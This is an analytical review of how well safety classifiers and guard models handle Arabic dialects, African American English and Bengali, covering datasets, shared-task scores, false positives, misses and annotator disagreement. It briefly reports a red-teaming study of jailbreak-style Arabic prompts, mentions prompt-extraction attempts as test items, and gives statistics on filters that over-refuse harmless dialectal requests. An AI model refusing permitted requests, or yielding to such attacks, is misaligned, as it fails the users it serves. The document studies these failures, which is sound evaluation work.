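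The prompts are also less natural than real requests. Their writers knew which label each one would get, and the Syrian team wrote the Palestinian and MSA prompts as well as its own. Zaghouani and colleagues warn that the data may not reflect the spontaneous, mixed-language text that people write online. The dataset has no Gulf, Yemeni, Sudanese, Tunisian or Libyan Arabic. Only researchers at recognized institutions can get access, and only for non-commercial work, which rules out training a commercial classifier on it.

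The earlier comparison tested MARBERTv2 and general language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 4,810 prompts. MARBERTv2 had a macro-F1 of 0.95, and the language models scored between 0.70 and 0.74. At identifying the category of harm, MARBERTv2 scored 0.90, and the language models scored between 0.57 and 0.69. Telling MARBERTv2 the dialect of each prompt changed its scores by at most 0.01.

MARBERTv2 made 143 mistakes on the safe/unsafe task, passing 79 unsafe prompts and flagging 64 safe ones. The test contains about four times as many unsafe prompts as safe ones, so the false-positive rate, about 7%, was higher than the miss rate, about 2%.

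### What the ArGuard scores measure

*ArGuard Shared Task* (Alam, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition built on both datasets. Teams trained their systems on prompts from ArabicDialectSafety, about 80% of them unsafe. For the test, the organizers added prompts from AraSafe, which lowered the unsafe share to 49%. Two teams tied for first on the safe/unsafe task with a macro-F1 of 0.984. The next team scored 0.924, the median entry about 0.72, and the organizers' simple system 0.592.

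Alam and colleagues attribute the difficulty to changes in the share of unsafe prompts and in the source of the prompts. The published counts suggest that the source was the larger problem. There are 19,219 unsafe prompts in ArabicDialectSafety and 19,218 in the competition's whole safe/unsafe dataset, so the roughly 3,000 prompts from AraSafe must all be safe. They make up about three quarters of the safe prompts in the test, and the counts by dialect imply that all of them are in MSA.

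One of the winning teams measured how much this mattered. In *AK_QMUL at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, Khairallah and Zubiaga (2026) fine-tuned Jais, an Arabic language model with 6.7 billion parameters. Trained without any AraSafe prompts, it scored only 0.624. It flagged 6,426 of the 7,809 test prompts, although only 3,851 were unsafe, so at least 2,575 of the 3,958 safe prompts were false alarms, a false-positive rate of at least 65%. A change in the share of unsafe prompts alone doesn't alter this rate, so the new safe prompts must have been quite different in the features the classifier used.

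Khairallah and Zubiaga then added 7,607 safe AraSafe prompts to the training data, as the rules allowed, and the score rose to 0.984. They removed any prompt that also appeared in the test data. But every AraSafe prompt in the training and test data was safe, so the classifier could score well by recognizing AraSafe's style. The 0.984 is therefore weak evidence that it can separate harmful requests from harmless ones in text from other sources.

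AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) had the same problem and solved it differently in *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks*. They first trained a simple classifier on lists of numbers that represent each prompt's meaning. It scored 0.93 on the development data, which came from the same source as the training data, but much lower on the final test data. They replaced it with a rule that compares a new prompt with the five most similar unsafe training examples and labels it safe if it is far enough from them. The rule scored 0.845.

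In a second task, teams had to name the category of harm, and the best score was 0.790. This result also depends on how the organizers combined the datasets. AraSafe uses different categories, so they converted its labels, and "illegal activities" became "bullying". About 475 of the 908 bullying prompts in the test came from that conversion, and the winning system found only 44% of the 908.

Khairallah and Zubiaga conclude that bullying is hard to recognize specifically in MSA, where their F1 for it was 0.46, against 0.81 to 0.97 in the dialects. But the converted prompts are all in MSA, and those labeled bullying include requests about illegal activity. The system may have been right not to classify many of these as bullying. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion was inexact but say it affected few test items, though judging by the counts, it seems to have affected a large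 number of the bullying items.

### Is Moroccan Arabic really harder?

MARBERTv2 had a macro-F1 of at least 0.95 on every variety in ArabicDialectSafety except Moroccan, where it scored 0.85. Moroccan prompts made up 10% of the test set but accounted for about 43% of the errors. This gap may reflect which safe prompts the dataset has for each dialect, rather than a difference between the dialects themselves.

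| Variety | All prompts | Safe, adult content | Safe, other topics | Unsafe, adult content | Macro-F1, safe/unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 11,619 | 0 | 1,843 | 3,775 | 0.96 |
| Syrian | 5,190 | 540 | 995 | 392 | 0.96 |
| Moroccan | 2,393 | 0 | 652 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Egyptian | 2,264 | 203 | 0 | 1,052 | 0.96 |
| Palestinian | 1,601 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Algerian | 984 | 199 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

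All the safe Algerian and Palestinian prompts are in the adult-content category, and neither dialect has an unsafe prompt there. One of the safe Palestinian examples asks about religious restrictions after marriage. A classifier could get every Algerian and Palestinian prompt right by labeling those about sex and marriage safe and all others unsafe, without having to tell harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic.

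The same rule would fail completely on the safe Moroccan prompts, which are about self-harm, harming others and harassment. One of them asks whether a sister will be upset about clothes that the writer borrowed and cut. To label these prompts correctly, the classifier has to identify what the writer wants. The high Algerian and Palestinian scores are therefore not evidence that the classifier handles those dialects better than Moroccan.

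The comparison with MSA and Syrian is fairer, because both have many safe prompts on the same difficult topics. MARBERTv2 scored 0.96 on each, so the Moroccan gap is probably real.

Zaghouani and colleagues give two explanations for the gap that are hard to reconcile. In one place they suggest that Moroccan is underrepresented in the training data. In another they say that it has enough training data, and that the cause is more likely a lack of North African text in pretraining. A shortage of labels could still be part of the explanation, since Syrian has more than twice as many prompts as Moroccan, and about 50% more safe ones on the difficult topics. Algerian scores higher than Moroccan with fewer than half as many prompts, but this doesn't rule out a shortage of labels, because the Algerian test is much easier.

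The ArGuard results provide a better test. MARBERTv2 got 87% of the 469 Moroccan test prompts right and Jais got 93.6%, so the number of errors fell from about 61 to 30, though Moroccan was still Jais's weakest dialect. Khairallah and Zubiaga had only slightly more Moroccan training data, because they added the development set, and the AraSafe prompts added none because they were all in MSA. Removing about half of the errors by changing the pretrained model, with nearly the same labels, suggests that the number of labels is not the main limit. It doesn't show that Moroccan text in pretraining made the difference, since Jais is also a much larger model.

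Zaghouani and colleagues also report a much larger gap in identifying the category of harm, with a macro-F1 of 0.69 for Moroccan and 0.80 for Algerian. This gap is probably an averaging error. MARBERTv2 classified 81% of the prompts correctly in both dialects. The Moroccan data has no adult-content prompts, and if that empty category was counted as a zero among the seven, the average over the other six would be 0.69 × 7/6, or about 0.80. Khairallah and Zubiaga averaged only over the categories present in each dialect, and their system scored 0.88 on both.

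### Very few labelled answers

Zaghouani and colleagues also tested how language models answer harmful requests in Arabic. They gave 500 prompts to seven models and used another model, GPT-5.2, to judge the 3,500 answers. It labeled 60 answers unsafe, with rates ranging from 0.2% to 4.6% across the seven models. The researchers conclude that such models generally refuse harmful dialectal requests or answer them in a harmless way, but they warn that the judge tended to miss unsafe answers.

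The human check suggests that the judge missed many unsafe answers. One annotator relabelled 242 answers, 7% of the data, and disagreed with the judge on 54 of them, giving a kappa of 0.44. The judge had flagged only 60 answers in the full dataset, so these figures are possible only if the annotator labelled at least about 70 of the 242 unsafe.

The sample can't have been random, because it contains far too many flagged answers. But even among the answers the judge had passed, the annotator called roughly 18% or more unsafe. If those answers were typical of the rest, about a fifth of all answers would be unsafe, instead of fewer than 5%. That estimate depends on a single annotator and on how the sample was chosen, so it shows mainly that the published rates are too uncertain to rely on.

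Abed, Khan and colleagues (2026) also found high rates of unsafe answers when people did the rating. In *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS*, they wrote 801 Arabic prompts designed to get around safety training and tried them on seven models. Most of the models failed on about half of the unsafe prompts, and automatic judges did poorly compared with the human raters. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Zaghouani and colleagues, because the prompts were deliberate attacks and some of the models, such as GPT-4o, were older.

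Automatic judges can also flag safe answers as unsafe. *Jais 2* (2026), which presents a newer family of Arabic models, discusses an earlier benchmark on which language models had seemed much less safe in Arabic than in English. The Jais 2 developers checked a random sample of answers by hand and found that the judge had wrongly flagged many safe ones, so they changed one of the questions it had to answer. They had an interest in a lower count because they were evaluating their own models, but their finding is a reason not to assume that every judge undercounts unsafe answers.

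Developers therefore can't rely on a language model to label Arabic answers for training an output classifier. They would need labels from people, but Zaghouani and colleagues collected only 242 such labels for answers to the 24,051 prompts in ArabicDialectSafety.

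## How dialect changes a classifier's errors

A classifier trained mainly on one variety of a language can make two opposite errors on another. It may flag harmless text (a false positive) because the dialect's words or spellings resemble ones it has learned to associate with abuse. It may also pass harmful text (a miss) because it doesn't recognize the words that make the text harmful.

A word whose meaning varies by dialect can cause both kinds of error. *OSACT4 Shared Task on Offensive Language Detection* (2020), which describes an entry in an Arabic competition, notes that عافية (*ʿafiya*) means "health" in Gulf, Egyptian, Iraqi and Levantine Arabic but can mean "fire" in Moroccan. Two constructed sentences show how this can mislead a classifier.

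| Constructed sentence | Levantine reading | Moroccan reading |
|---|---|---|
| الله يعطيك العافية (*allah yaʿtik el-ʿafye*) | "God give you health", a common way to say thank you | "God give you fire", which sounds like a curse |
| شعل العافية فدار جارك (*shʿel l-ʿafya f dar jarek*) | Roughly "light the health in your neighbour's house", which makes no sense | "Set fire to your neighbour's house" |

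A classifier trained on Moroccan text might flag an assistant for thanking a Lebanese user. One trained on Levantine text might pass the second sentence, because the key word appears mostly in greetings in its training data. Adding the word to a blocklist would fix this error but make the first one worse.

### Over-flagging of African American English

The first clear evidence of over-flagging came from two 2019 studies of African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. In an example from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), the moderation service Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" as 6% toxic and the AAE version, "I saw his ass yesterday", as 95% toxic, although AAE speakers don't consider the second toxic.

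Sap and colleagues examined two widely used sets of labelled tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model that had used tweet locations and census data to learn which words are typical of which groups. In the smaller set, of about 25,000 tweets, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". A classifier trained on these labels made very different errors on the two dialects.

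| Result on test tweets | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets without the "offensive" label that the classifier called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Offensive or hateful tweets that it called neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |

The classifier flagged harmless tweets far more often when they were in AAE, but it also missed less abuse in AAE. Both differences would be expected if the dialect raised every tweet's score. The classifier's accuracy was still higher on AAE, which is possible only if at least 88% of the AAE test tweets were labeled "offensive". With so few harmless tweets, the false alarms hardly lowered the average. Someone comparing only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for AAE speakers.

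Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern across classifiers they trained on five datasets. They ran the classifiers on tweets from users who wrote mostly in AAE and from users who wrote mostly in white-aligned English. One classifier labelled 17.3% of the AAE tweets offensive, against 6.5% of the others. Another labelled 17.8% abusive, against 8.0%. Only the racism category reversed the pattern, with one classifier applying that label to 0.1% of the AAE tweets and 0.3% of the others.

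Nobody had labelled these tweets, so real differences in content could explain part of the gap. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the same swear word or slur. In most cases the gap shrank but did not disappear.

Part of the problem comes from the labels. In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, online workers rated 1,351 tweets. Some saw only the tweet, others also saw its likely dialect, and others were asked to consider the author's likely race.

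| Information besides the tweet | Ratings of AAE tweets as offensive to someone | Ratings of AAE tweets as offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the drop from 26.9% to 23.2%. The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the speaker, but it doesn't show which labels are right. About 75% of the annotators were white, and some may have given lower ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that giving annotators such information can also strengthen their biases. Choosing annotators by race may not solve the problem either, since *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found no effect of annotators' race on their ratings of AAE posts.

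*How AI Fails* (2025) reports that a publicly available classifier gave African American English (AAE) texts an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for standard American English texts. These are raw averages, so they don't separate the effect of dialect from differences in content.

### Missed harm, and filters that fail in both directions

The best recent test of both errors is *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), which examines text filters for image generators. It used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in five English dialects. Every dialect prompt has a standard English counterpart with the same meaning, so differences in topic can't explain the results. The table shows results for three of the dialects.

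| Filter and measure | Standard | AAE | Chicano English | Jamaican English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, harmless prompts flagged | 15.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% | 8.0% |
| LatentGuard, harmful prompts flagged | 37.3% | 52.4% | 45.2% | 41.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation API, harmful prompts flagged | 30.0% | 26.9% | 28.2% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged many more harmless prompts in two of the three dialects but fewer in the third, Jamaican English. OpenAI's filter missed more harmful prompts in all three. LatentGuard's false alarm rate on harmless prompts rose from 3.8% to 8.1% in African American English. Kim and colleagues describe LatentGuard's results as over-flagging, but those results include flags on harmful prompts, which are correct.

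The researchers tested whether the filters simply react badly to unfamiliar text. They added random typos to the standard prompts until a language model's numerical representation of each prompt had shifted as much as it did for the dialect version. The typos changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so the dialect features themselves must affect the filter's errors.

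In a smaller test, OpenAI's filter caught 27.7% of the harmful prompts in MSA and 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. It caught 31.9% in standard German and 24.1% in Bavarian. The false-positive rate stayed below 0.5% in all four. For Arabic, the loss from dialect is small compared with the 72% of harmful prompts the filter already missed in MSA. No native speakers checked the dialect prompts, in English or in the other languages.

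The losses can be larger on text that people wrote themselves. *Content-Localization based System for Analyzing Sentiment and Hate Behaviors* (2023) compares two hate-speech classifiers, one trained on English data adapted to Levantine Arabic and the other on English data adapted to Gulf Arabic. On real Levantine tweets, the Levantine classifier caught 67% of the hate speech and the Gulf classifier only 38%. *Content-Localization based Neural Machine Translation for Informal Dialectal Arabic* (2023) reports 67% for the Levantine classifier and 54% for the Gulf classifier when the training data was adapted from Spanish instead. Even the Levantine classifier missed a third of the hate speech, so dialect mismatch explains only part of the misses.

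Dialect also affects the models that write the answers. *SalamahBench* contains 8,270 harmful prompts, each in MSA and five dialects. A model's safety in MSA did not predict whether it would be safer or less safe in dialect, or by how much. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open models refused less often when an English instruction contained dialect features, and more often when the user stated a Black identity. If a model refuses less often in a dialect, more harmful answers may reach the output classifier in the variety where the classifier is least reliable.

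### Language models as toxicity judges

Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024, *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*) studied whether language models judge toxicity consistently across dialects. They took English statements that people had rated for toxicity and produced versions in 60 varieties from 10 language groups.

Machine translation produced the text for most languages, including nine varieties of Arabic. Programs that convert standard text into dialect produced the English and Finnish dialect versions. For one Bengali variety, a speaker from Dhaka retold the sentences in casual speech, and speech recognition software transcribed the recordings. Three small language models, with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, then rated every version.

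Faisal and colleagues calculated three kinds of consistency.

| Consistency | Calculation | Average of three models |
|---|---|---|
| With human ratings | average accuracy over all varieties | 49.2% |
| Across dialects | 1 − average absolute difference in accuracy between a standard variety and its dialects | 96.2% |
| Across languages | 1 − variance of accuracy over the standard varieties | 99.4% |

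The judge's agreement with human raters was clearly the weakest. But the raters had scored the English originals, so if a translation garbled or softened an insult, the study counted any resulting disagreement as the judge's mistake.

The study ranks dialects as the next weakest area, but this ranking depends on the formulas, because the language score is based on variance and the dialect score on the average gap. Suppose a judge is 40% accurate in five languages and 60% accurate in five others. The variance is 0.01, so its consistency across languages is 99% despite a gap of 20 points. The average language score of 99.4% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 points between languages, while the 96.2% for dialects corresponds to an average gap of about 4 points. In percentage points, the judges' accuracy varied more between languages than between a standard variety and its dialects.

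A high dialect consistency score can also hide errors. A judge that wrongly flags harmless statements in the standard variety and misses the same number of toxic ones in dialect would score 100%, because its accuracy is the same in both. For a safety classifier, the miss rate and the false-positive rate in each dialect are more useful than this score.

### BanglaVeilGuard: high recall and many refusals

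*BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) presents a small filter for requests in six written forms of Bengali: standard Bengali, romanized Bengali, Banglish (here romanized Bengali with English words), Bengali script with English words, misspelled Bengali, and regional dialect.

The filter keeps the original request and adds versions with normalized spelling and Bengali equivalents for common romanized words. A simple statistical model then uses letter sequences, words and features such as the share of Latin letters to estimate the probability that the request is unsafe, safe, or safe but sensitive. The filter blocks a request if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. It sends the request for review if no label has a probability above 0.55. In the experiments, requests sent for review never reached the language model either.

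BanglaVeilGuard caught 88.5% of the unsafe requests. Two general guard models, Qwen3Guard and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, caught 55.2% and 41.7%. This comparison favours BanglaVeilGuard, because its training data came from the same sources as the test data.

Harmless requests were refused most often when they were written in dialect. With the filter in front of Claude Opus 4.8 or either of two small Bengali models, 73.3% of harmless dialectal requests ended in a refusal, compared with 33% to 40% of those in standard Bengali. But the 73.3% figure is based on only 15 requests, 11 of which were refused. A run with another model, TigerLLM, probably gives a better estimate because it used all 28 harmless dialectal requests in the test set. In that run, 60.7% were refused, compared with 33.3% for standard Bengali.

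Dialect may not explain the whole difference. The dialectal texts came from a hate-speech dataset, while the texts in other forms came from safety benchmarks for language models. The harmless dialectal texts may therefore resemble abuse in their topics as well as their wording.

Much of the over-refusal comes from the review rule. TituLLM, one of the small Bengali models, refused nothing without the filter, so the filter caused every refusal in its guarded run. The published percentages fit the following counts.

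| Decision | Harmful requests (of 96) | Harmless requests (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked as unsafe | 85 | 18 |
| Blocked for review | 5 | 20 |
| Passed | 6 | 52 |

The review rule blocked four harmless requests for every harmful one. Hassan and Hossain suggest that the filter treats dialect and misspellings as a sign of uncertainty. Judging by this test alone, an operator could drop the rule and lose little protection.

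The paper also reports that Claude Opus 4.8, without the filter, gave unsafe answers to 93.8% of the harmful requests. This figure is unreliable because the scoring program counted every answer without a typical refusal phrase as unsafe, even if the answer was safe. Hassan and Hossain also cut Claude's answers off at 128 tokens. Many answers reached that limit, and any refusal or safe redirection after it was lost. They acknowledge both problems.

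Some of the "unsafe" requests were also harmless. One printed example asks whether the assistant has security measures against attempts to extract its instructions, and a helpful reply would count as a successful attack.

The groups were also small. The paper gives a test size of 354 requests, 204 of them harmful, but the 93.8% matches 90 of 96 harmful requests, with 16 requests in each written form. For 15 successes out of 16, the 95% confidence interval runs from 72% to 99%. The groups are too small to show in which form Claude was least safe, though their size doesn't explain the high overall figure. The drop to 6.3% with the filter mainly reflects how many requests the filter blocked, not how many dangerous answers it prevented.

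### Formal and casual Bengali

Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026), in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, judged answers by their content instead. They tested 18 language models on 879 harmful prompts about crimes and other harms in Bangladesh, in versions that differed in language and register, the style a writer chooses for a situation. A native speaker wrote 309 prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 generated the other 570, and native speakers reviewed them. A judge model called an answer partly harmful if it named tactics or sources, and fully harmful if it gave details such as doses, prices or complete steps. Two guard models also checked the answers.

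| Version of the prompt | Partly or fully harmful | Fully harmful | Flagged by Llama Guard 4 | Flagged by gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct English | 50.4% | 18.7% | 18.9% | 54.0% |
| Formal news Bengali | 63.3% | 13.5% | 22.4% | 74.4% |
| Official Bengali | 55.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% | 69.4% |
| Casual Bengali with English words | 45.8% | 7.7% | 20.1% | 53.3% |

Nonstandard language does not always lead to more harmful answers. Casual Bengali, which is closest to how young people text, produced the fewest, and the formal standard produced the most.

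However, the versions differ in framing as well as register. The formal prompts ask for something like a newspaper investigation, while the casual ones ask a friend for help or describe an emergency. One of the researchers read 200 harmful or partly harmful answers to formal prompts, and 194 of them imitated a news article, with the dangerous details in the body. The framing may explain much of the 17-point gap. The study also has no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether either guard over-flags formal or casual Bengali.

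This study does give some reason to doubt the BanglaVeilGuard result for Claude. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model than Opus 4.8, gave partly or fully harmful answers to only 17.1% of this study's prompts. BanglaVeilGuard used different prompts, but its rate of 93.8% for the stronger model seems implausible.

The results for the guards are more relevant to output classifiers. The judge agreed fairly well with gpt-oss-safeguard on whether an answer was at least partly harmful (a kappa of 0.67), but its agreement with Llama Guard 4 was barely above chance (0.014). Islam and colleagues attribute the low agreement to a stricter threshold, because Llama Guard flagged 15.4% of answers, close to the share that were fully harmful.

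A stricter threshold alone can't explain the kappa of 0.014. If Llama Guard had flagged only answers that the judge also rated harmful, kappa would have been about 0.27. The actual value implies that about 56% of the flagged answers were at least partly harmful, compared with 54% of all answers. Flagged answers were therefore barely more likely to be harmful than the average answer, and changing the threshold alone may not help much.

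Missing vocabulary is one possible cause of such failures. Islam and colleagues searched 80,587 prompts from twelve English safety datasets for 20 terms that name harms common in Bangladesh. Only "dowry" appeared, and only once. "Methamphetamine" appeared 290 times, but *yaba*, the local name for pills that contain it, never did. A guard trained on such data has no examples showing that *yaba* is a drug.

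### Routing, tags or joint training

Developers have three main ways to handle several dialects. They can identify the dialect and route the text to a specialized classifier, give a single classifier a tag that names the dialect, or train one classifier on all dialects without tags.

Routing works well only if the program that identifies the dialect is accurate. Suppose it sends a share e of Levantine hate speech to the Gulf classifier by mistake. With the 67% and 38% reported above,

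recall = (1 − e) × 0.67 + e × 0.38.

Recall falls to 64% if 10% of the texts go to the wrong classifier, and to 58% if 30% do. A joint classifier that caught 63% would do better than routing if more than 14% of the texts were misrouted. That error rate is quite possible for short or mixed texts. Routing also divides the training data, so an Algerian classifier trained only on the Algerian part of ArabicDialectSafety would have fewer than 1,000 examples.

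A dialect tag keeps all the training data together and could in principle help a classifier identify which meaning of *ʿafiya* applies. But in tests by Zaghouani and colleagues, human-assigned tags did not raise any system's safe/unsafe macro-F1, and they lowered one language model's score from 0.74 to 0.70. Automatically assigned tags would contain more errors, so they are unlikely to help more. These tests don't rule out a benefit for the few words whose meanings conflict, because such words would hardly affect an average.

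Dialect tags can also cause errors. If most training examples in a dialect are unsafe, the classifier can learn to treat the tag as evidence of harm, much as the 2019 classifiers treated features of AAE.

Training on standard English and dialects together has the most direct support. When Kim and colleagues trained a filter on standard English alone, its false-positive rates on the dialects and on standard English differed by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The gap disappeared when they trained on equal amounts of all six varieties, and it was only 0.1 points when 1% of the training data (roughly 40 prompts) was in dialect. With 0.5% it was 5.2 points, and repeating the dialect examples more often during training reduced it to 3.0, although results varied widely between training runs.

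Forty examples may not be enough in practice. The harmful prompts came from a safety benchmark and the harmless ones from ordinary photo captions, so the two groups are easy to tell apart, and the balanced filter got almost every test prompt right. The same language model also wrote the dialect versions for both training and testing, and real dialect is more varied. Even after joint training on ArabicDialectSafety, performance on Moroccan was still well below that on the other varieties.

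Another approach trains the classifier to ignore dialect. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training, which penalizes the classifier when the dialect can be predicted from its internal representation. This substantially reduced false positives on AAE and barely affected overall performance. The method suits cases where dialect is wrongly associated with abuse. It is riskier for Arabic, where the classifier may need dialect information to interpret a word such as *ʿafiya*.

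Joint training is therefore the best starting point if each dialect has both harmful and harmless examples on the same topics. Developers can then test the classifier on pairs of sentences whose meaning changes with the dialect, and add a dialect tag if it gets many of them wrong. Routing makes sense only for dialects that a program can identify reliably and that have enough data to train a separate classifier.

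## When annotators disagree about the label

Miss rates and false-positive rates compare a classifier's output with labels chosen by annotators, who often disagree about the same text. Most datasets settle these disagreements by majority vote. If two of three annotators call a comment offensive, the final label is "offensive", and a classifier that outputs the third annotator's label is counted as wrong. Whether this should count as an error depends on why the annotators disagreed.

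### Four causes of disagreement

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement. Annotators may misunderstand the task or do it carelessly, the written policy may leave a case open, or people may disagree about what is harmful. Dialect adds a fourth cause, because an annotator from Riyadh may not understand a comment from Casablanca.

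| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness or a misread task | An annotator labels the user's hateful question instead of the assistant's refusal | Training, and test items with known answers |
| Unclear guidelines | The policy bans offensive language but doesn't mention quotations | A clearer rule |
| Unfamiliar dialect | A Saudi annotator misses a Moroccan insult | An annotator who speaks the dialect |
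| Different values | Two annotators understand a remark about women's dress, but only one finds it sexist | A decision about whose view counts, or a label that keeps both |

Oesterling and colleagues looked for their three causes of disagreement in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations. They fitted a few readable rules to each person's labels and compared them with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some annotators mistakenly flagged conversations in which only the user said anything harmful, although the task was to judge the assistant's reply. Others flagged replies that changed the subject instead of contradicting the user, or that asked a friendly question about a harmful topic. The policy did not cover these cases, and any rule that settles them involves a value judgment, so unclear guidelines are hard to separate from different values.

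Sorting individual disagreements is hard even for the people who made the dataset. In *ToxiREX* (2026), which covers toxic comments in context, some disagreements were plain errors, and others weren't real disagreements because both answers were correct. But many were difficult to classify because they depended on an earlier choice by the same annotators.

### Kappa for three annotators

With three annotators, a common measure is Fleiss' kappa, which averages agreement over all pairs. Suppose three people label ten comments.

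| Votes for "offensive" | Comments | Share of pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 of 3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 of 3 | 2 | 1 |

The average agreement is (6 × 1 + 4 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.73. The annotators cast 12 of their 30 votes for "offensive", so two people voting at random in that proportion would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. Kappa is (0.73 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.44. The annotators were unanimous on 60% of the comments, but we can't tell from kappa which of the four causes led them to disagree on the other 40%.

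### How an Algerian corpus explained its disagreements

For *Offensive Language Detection in Under-resourced Algerian Dialectal Arabic Language*, Boucherit and Abainia (2022) collected 10,258 Facebook comments in Arabic script and Arabizi. Five native speakers labelled them as normal, offensive, or abusive (containing swear words or sexual content). Two people labelled each comment, and a third chose the label when they disagreed. The team dropped 1,509 comments, some because they were unclear or hard to label.

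The first two annotators agreed on 6,898 of the remaining 8,749 comments, or 79%. The paper doesn't report kappa, but if both annotators assigned the labels in the same proportions as the final dataset, kappa would be about 0.65. Dropping the hard comments probably raised that figure.

Boucherit and Abainia attribute the disagreements to the annotators' gender, age, culture and beliefs, and to poor training. They also suggest that the third-round annotators were so familiar with offensive language that they saw it as normal. Their evidence is that the third-round labels match only 27.5% of the final offensive labels and 16.9% of the abusive ones.

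The third-round annotators seem to match so few labels simply because they saw only the comments on which the first two annotators disagreed. The published counts support this explanation. The first two annotators agreed on 1,108 of the 1,334 abusive comments, which leaves 226, and the third-round labels match exactly 226. For offensive comments, 886 were left and the third-round labels match 887. The third-round annotators were also the same two people who had done the first round, on different parts of the data. The corpus therefore provides no good evidence that familiarity with insults caused the disagreement. The classifiers in the paper were trained only on the final labels.

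### Agreement falls as text becomes more dialectal

Unfamiliar dialects are easier to study, because a program can estimate how far a sentence departs from Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024) used such a score in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*. The score runs from 0 for MSA to 1 for strongly dialectal text. They analysed 15 sets of labels from nine collections, whose creators had assigned texts to annotators without regard to dialect. For each set, the researchers estimated how the odds of full agreement change with the score.

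| Collection | Texts | Share close to MSA | Labels for which agreement clearly falls | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted news-site comments | about 32,000 | 63% | None | Offensive |
| MPOLD | 4,000 | 28% | None | Offensive |
| YouTube Cyberbullying | 15,050 | 10% | Offensive | None |
| ASAD | 95,000 | 36% | Sentiment | None |
| ArSAS | 21,064 | 57% | None | Sentiment, speech act |
| ArSarcasm | 10,547 | 57% | Sarcasm, sentiment | Dialect |
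| Mawqif | 4,121 | 58% | Sarcasm, sentiment, stance | None |
| iSarcasm test set | 1,400 | 31% | Sarcasm | Dialect |
| DART | 24,279 | 1% | None | Dialect |

Agreement clearly fell as text became more dialectal in eight of the 12 datasets that were not about identifying the dialect. In all eight, the logistic regression coefficient was below −0.2, so the odds of full agreement were at least 18% lower for fully dialectal text than for standard text. If annotators agreed fully on 70% of standard texts, they would agree fully on at most 66% of fully dialectal ones. The fall was often much larger than this. When the task was to identify the dialect, strongly dialectal sentences were easier to label, and agreement rose.

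Only one of the three offensive-language datasets is among the eight of 12, so the evidence for safety work is weaker than that count suggests. In that dataset, an Iraqi, an Egyptian and a Libyan labelled comments from all over the Arab world.

The decline in agreement was most consistent for texts with negative labels such as "not offensive". Keleg and colleagues suggest that people must understand a whole text to call it harmless, whereas one familiar insult is enough to call it offensive. In one strongly dialectal comment, all three annotators could have relied on the standard Arabic for "you insect". Their agreement doesn't make the label right, since the rest of the comment might have shown that the writer was joking. If Keleg and colleagues are right, the labels for harmless dialectal text, which a classifier needs to avoid false alarms, may also be the least reliable.

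Keleg and colleagues recommend giving strongly dialectal texts to native speakers of that dialect first. Speakers of any dialect can label texts close to Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). In four of the nine collections, more than half of the texts are close to MSA.

### MuDAS keeps every vote

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) presents MuDAS, a dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. For each dialect, three native speakers judged whether each comment was sexist, and the dataset includes all three votes.

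The researchers chose 68 videos by topic, such as divorce or women's work, instead of searching for slurs. A language model then picked out likely sexist comments so that the annotators would see more of them. In a first pilot, annotators only had to live in the country, and some labeled comments very differently from the rest. After that, the researchers also required annotators to be citizens born there.

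| | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 2,257 | 2,149 | 2,325 | 6,731 |
| Sexist by majority vote | 42.7% | 34.5% | 49.2% | 42.3% |
| Contested (a two-to-one vote) | 37.8% | 29.5% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| Kappa | 0.486 | 0.565 | 0.533 | 0.532 |
| Share each annotator called sexist | 37–49% | 32–36% | 33–55% | 32–55% |

Random slips would explain less than a third of this disagreement. Every annotator was at least 95% accurate on 450 hidden test comments with clear answers. Annotators also labelled 96 comments twice and gave the same label 93.4% of the time. If they differed only through random slips, two annotators would disagree about as often as one annotator disagrees with their own earlier label, or 6.6% of the time. But pairs of annotators actually disagreed on 22.7% of the comments on average.

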